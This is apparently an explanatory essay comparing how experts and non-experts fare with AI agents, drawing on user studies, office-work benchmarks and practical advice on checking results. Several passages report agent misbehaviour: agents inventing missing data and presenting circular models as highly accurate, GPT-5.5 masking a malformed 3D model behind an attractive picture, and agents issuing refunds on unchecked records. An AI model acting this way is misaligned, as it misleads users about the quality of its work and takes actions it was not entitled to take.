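The comparison adjusts for the kind of work, its estimated value and whether the user worked in software. Most of the benefit came from moving from novice to intermediate, which suggests that a working knowledge of the subject is nearly as useful as mastery.

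A coding background mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. Managers did slightly better than software professionals, but that may be because they are more likely to tell Claude they got what they wanted.

That last possibility is a serious weakness in the measure. If a restaurant owner thanks Claude for a booking app that occasionally loses a reservation, the session can count as a verified success. The true gap between novices and experts could therefore be larger than the one in the table. It could also be smaller, because a session that goes badly may make the user look like a novice, and novices may be less likely to leave evidence such as saved code.

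### Experts and novices with the same agent

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave 20 professionals at a large technology company the same agent, GitHub Copilot with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The task came from a real hiring test for data scientists and contained a trap, which the instructions disclosed, in that the data did not record who had left.

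With no further guidance, the agent invents the missing information. Suppose it labels everyone with few meetings as having left, then uses the number of meetings to predict who left. The predictions will match the invented labels almost every time but provide no information about real departures. In trials before the study, the agent produced circular models like this with a reported accuracy of about 90% or more.

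The researchers divided participants by their self-reported experience in data science, and two researchers checked the grading of every result.

| | Experts (8) | Novices (12) |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the whole analysis and showed example results | 2 | 6 |
| Average score for valid methods | 59% | 50% |
| Average score for understanding their own work | 51% | 22% |
| Circular models, among those who built one | 4 of 6 | 7 of 9 |

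(The averages leave out a few participants whose work was too incomplete to grade.)

Novices finished more of the task, while experts spent more of their time exploring the data and directing the agent. But expertise did little to prevent circular models. None of the 11 people with circular models noticed the problem, and the only two participants who recognized or deliberately avoided it were professional data scientists. Three of the eight experts scored zero for understanding, including one who handed the work to several agents and ran out of time before reading the result.

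Participants' confidence did not indicate how good their work was. Those who trusted AI more at the start were much more confident in their results (a correlation of 0.68), but their work was no more complete or valid. One designer sent only two prompts, the second asking whether the result included everything required. The resulting analysis was complete but circular, and the designer could not explain how it worked.

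With 20 people from one company, the nine-point difference in validity could easily be due to chance. Half an hour is also short for a task that job applicants had days to complete, so experts might have overtaken the novices with more time.

A larger experiment found a similar split between finishing and understanding. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a variant of tic-tac-toe as a web page. Some students had an agent that edited their code. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write the code themselves.

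Students who knew more about web programming built better games with the chatbot, but prior knowledge made no clear difference with the agent, because nearly everyone who used it did well. Students with the agent also finished faster, but they answered far fewer questions about their own code correctly, and the weaker programmers understood the least. When everyone then had to add features without the agent, the students who had used it did little better than the others.

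Skill does matter when the building task leaves more room for it. In *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (Thorgeirsson, 2026), 100 students had to create software only by describing what they wanted. Students with better results in computer science did better, even after adjusting for general cognitive ability, and so did better writers. Both experiments used students, and Balepur and colleagues used GPT-4.1, which is now old, so neither shows how a complete beginner does with a current agent.

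### Which errors do non-experts miss?

Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, asked ten marketing and sales professionals with no professional experience in programming or data science to judge eight AI-written analyses of a television maker's sales. Participants saw plain-language explanations but no code. Each task included a warning that the AI often makes mistakes, and the three best reviewers earned a bonus.

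No flaw was obvious to everyone, and all ten participants missed some that could have led to a bad decision. Several of the missed flaws could be spotted without technical knowledge. When the AI explained sudden peaks in sales without considering holidays, most of the marketers did not object, although they would presumably have thought of holidays if a colleague had asked them the same question. They were better at spotting errors in the text than at noticing omissions.

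Listing the AI's steps separately helped people notice one flaw. The AI had to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tested only $1,000. Five of ten people noticed this when they read ordinary paragraphs, compared with eight of nine when the steps were listed separately. When the researchers also listed alternatives to each step, only four of nine noticed, perhaps because the alternatives were too technical and distracted from the obvious problem.

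The analyses came from Llama 3.1, a 2024 model, and current agents would make fewer of these mistakes. The reviewers' difficulty is less likely to have changed, because it depends on what people notice.

Non-experts know that agents make mistakes. In the survey *From Prompting to Verification* (2026), non-developers agreed about as strongly as professionals that AI-written code can look correct but behave incorrectly. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), 12 of 16 Excel users worried about missing errors they would have caught when working by hand. But people can worry about errors without knowing where to look for them, and participants in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) expected more severe failures to be harder to notice.

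Personal accounts of success need particular caution because they can include programs with faults that their owners haven't discovered yet. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025) reviewed practitioners' descriptions of building software by prompting. Of the experiences described, 64% were of quick success and 11% were of code that broke down or a project that its maker abandoned. Beginners may also be unable to fix the failures they do notice. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) mentions one who pasted 31 error messages in a row back into the tool.

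### Results on office and freelance work

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on 240 real projects from freelancers on Upwork, including floor plans, advertising videos and data analysis. Half of the projects took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, three trained evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported in July 2026 that Claude Fable 5 met this standard on 15.8% of projects, Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. When the benchmark launched, the best agent met it on 2.5%.

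*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks from professionals in 44 occupations who had 14 years of experience on average. Epoch AI explains that other experts in each field compare a model's document or spreadsheet with a professional's without knowing which is which. In the first results, from September 2025, experts judged Claude Opus 4.1's work at least as good as the professional's 47.6% of the time, according to Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025).

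The tasks in *APEX-Agents* (2026) come from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, and require agents to find information across many files and programs. In January the best model scored 24.0%. By late November, Gemini 4 Carbon had reached 84.2% and Claude Fable 5.2 80.1%, according to Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*.

| Benchmark | Who grades | What counts as acceptable | Top score at the date given |
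|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Three trained people | A reasonable client would accept it as at least as good as the freelancer's work | 15.8% (July 2026) |
| GDPval | Experts in the occupation | At least as good as a professional's work in a blind comparison | 47.6% (September 2025, first results) |
| APEX-Agents | An AI model | Meets yes-or-no criteria, with no credit for hedged answers | 84.2% (November 2026) |

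These percentages aren't comparable. Agents are weaker at video and 3D design than at documents, and the Remote Labor Index has a higher standard and no results for the newest models. The GDPval figure dates from the benchmark's launch, and later models have scored higher. Newer rankings such as Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* compare models with one another, so they don't show whether a professional would accept any model's work.

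Part of the rise in scores on APEX-Agents comes from changes to the test. In *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*, Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) explain that scores went up because they rewrote tasks so that each has one correct answer that the agent can find in the files. They also stopped giving credit to models that hedged by offering several answers. A non-expert who receives two valuations can't choose between them as an experienced banker could, so a hedged answer is often no better for them than a wrong one.

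Results also differ widely within a profession. A third of the tasks in APEX-Agents are in corporate law, and the best agent completes more than four fifths of the full set. On Harvey LAB, a set of 1,749 legal tasks that attorneys wrote, the best score is 27.4%. Someone who needs legal work can't tell from either score whether a particular contract will be sound.

AI graders can be too generous. The Center for AI Safety built one that inspected the agent's files as a client would. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times the 6.3% that human graders accepted. In one project, a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator and a crude, malformed 3D model. The deception is easy to see in the 3D file, but a client who looks only at the picture would be pleased. The APEX-Agents grader's scores are probably less inflated, because it has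 a narrower job and Bennett and colleagues found it more accurate than individual human graders on a sample of criteria.

Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the tasks in all three benchmarks are well defined and fairly self-contained. This makes the results optimistic, especially for non-experts. On GDPval and APEX-Agents, people who know the field prepared the tasks and decided what a good answer looks like, and a non-expert has to work without either kind of help.

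Non-experts also have no way to notice some of the errors that remain. On the harder financial spreadsheets in *MBABench-2.0* (2026), the best agent got 59% right. Stronger agents made far fewer mistakes in building the spreadsheet, such as recording a tax payment as income, but they were no better at professional judgment, meaning the standard practices that an expert follows without being told. A careful non-expert might spot a payment with the wrong sign, but not a breach of a convention he or she has never heard of.

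### Do agents help novices or experts more?

The evidence suggests that agents help novices more than experts with finishing a task, which may be because agents supply skills that novices lack. Experts seem to benefit more when it comes to getting the task right, which may be because they write better requests and catch more mistakes.

To measure whether experts or novices gain more from an agent, a study has to compare people with and without one. Balepur and colleagues made this comparison, if their limited chatbot counts as working without an agent, and the agent removed the stronger programmers' advantage in building the game. Anthropic's sessions all involved an agent. Experts succeeded more often in them, but they would also have outperformed novices without Claude, so the novices may still have gained more.

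How far a person is from the field also seems to matter. *The GenAI Wall Effect* (Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with generative AI at a large British company. The participants were employees who regularly write articles for the company's website, marketing specialists who don't, and technology specialists such as software developers (Fortune, 2026). According to Business Report's *The ‘AI wall’ is real, and it’s limiting what workers can do*, the marketers with AI nearly matched the writers at developing ideas for articles, but the writers remained better at the writing itself, and the technology specialists gained little. The participants used AI as an assistant. An agent that does the whole job might narrow the gap further, but it would not help the developers recognize a good article.

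Better agents should help non-experts in any case, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose an expert catches 80% of an agent's bad results and a non-expert catches 20%. The table gives the share of the work they accept that is wrong:

| | Agent right 80% of the time | Agent right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 4.8% | 1.0% |
| Non-expert | 16.7% | 4.0% |

A non-expert with the better agent ends up with fewer errors than an expert with the worse one. Even a non-expert who catches nothing would accept only 5% bad work from the better agent. An expert using the same agent is still four times safer. The non-expert's 4% error rate may be fine for a list of possible suppliers but unacceptable for payroll.

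Agents serve non-experts well in much everyday work, where a finished result is useful and mistakes do little harm or show up quickly. When a hidden error could do serious harm, experts get more out of the same agent. The Ma study suggests that they get this benefit only if they use their expertise, which takes time they had hoped to save.

### What a non-expert can check

Non-experts can often test what a result does, even if they can't judge how the agent made it. The table shows how this applies to the booking app and the tax analysis.

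| | Manager with a booking app | Programmer with a tax analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Can check alone | Make, change and cancel bookings; try to book the same table twice | Compare income and expenses with bank records; confirm that each cited rule exists and applies to the right year |
| Can ask the agent about | Where the app stores customers' details, and who can open them | Which assumptions change the tax bill most |
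| Needs someone who knows the field | Whether a stranger could get at the details; whether another developer could maintain the code | Whether a rule or deduction is missing; whether the tax office would accept the treatment |

The most useful question a non-expert can ask is probably where a piece of information came from. In the Ma study, asking "How do we know who left the company?" would have exposed the circular models without any statistics. Yet five of the 12 novices and three of the eight experts could not say afterwards whether the data showed who had left, although they had been told in the instructions that it didn't.

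Asking for the agent's steps as a short numbered list also helps, since this made the untested prices easier to notice. Before reading the list, the non-expert can write down what they expect to matter. A marketer who has written down "holidays" is more likely to notice that the analysis never mentions them.

Another test is to give the agent a case with a known answer. The programmer could have it work out last year's taxes and compare the result with the return an accountant already filed. A large difference is a clear warning. A match is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the agent will correctly handle anything that has changed since, such as a new tax rule or a house sale.

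Running the same task twice is weaker evidence. If the two answers differ, at least one is wrong, but if they agree, the agent may have made the same mistake both times. Asking the agent to review its own work has the same limitation. Two novices in the Ma study tried it, and their models were still circular. In the Remote Labor Index, a separate agent that acted as a demanding client improved the results, so a second agent is worth using to raise quality, but it can't replace a person who knows the field.

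### When to bring in an expert

An expert can often help most before the agent starts. In half an hour, an accountant can list the records the analysis needs and the two or three most common mistakes. The programmer can then put these into the request and the done condition. This is much quicker than finding the same mistakes in a finished 20-page report.

In office work, a colleague often has the information an agent needs, but agents don't reliably ask. In *CoworkerBench* (2026), which places agents in a simulated organization, agents failed 274 checks because they relied on summaries, logs or assumptions instead of asking the engineer, lawyer or other colleague who had the answer. They failed another 205 because they issued refunds or took other actions based on records they hadn't checked. Users can prevent some of these failures by naming the right colleague in the request.

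An expert who reviews the work at the end needs the original request, the agent's assumptions and the underlying files as well as the polished result. In the bathroom project, an architect who received only the picture would have been as easy to mislead as the client.

Whether a final review is worth paying for depends mostly on how much an error would cost. Suppose an accountant charges $300, the analysis has a 10% chance of a serious error, and the accountant would catch 80% of such errors. The review then has an 8% chance of preventing a serious error, so it is worth the fee if the error would cost more than $3,750. A tax return with large sums at stake would justify the review, but a rough estimate of next year's tax bill would not.

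A non-expert rarely knows how likely an error is, and the agent's confidence is a poor guide. The possible loss is easier to estimate. If the result involves customers' personal data, a legal filing or an irreversible payment, it makes sense to pay for an expert review even when everything looks fine, because non-experts usually can't spot a bad result.
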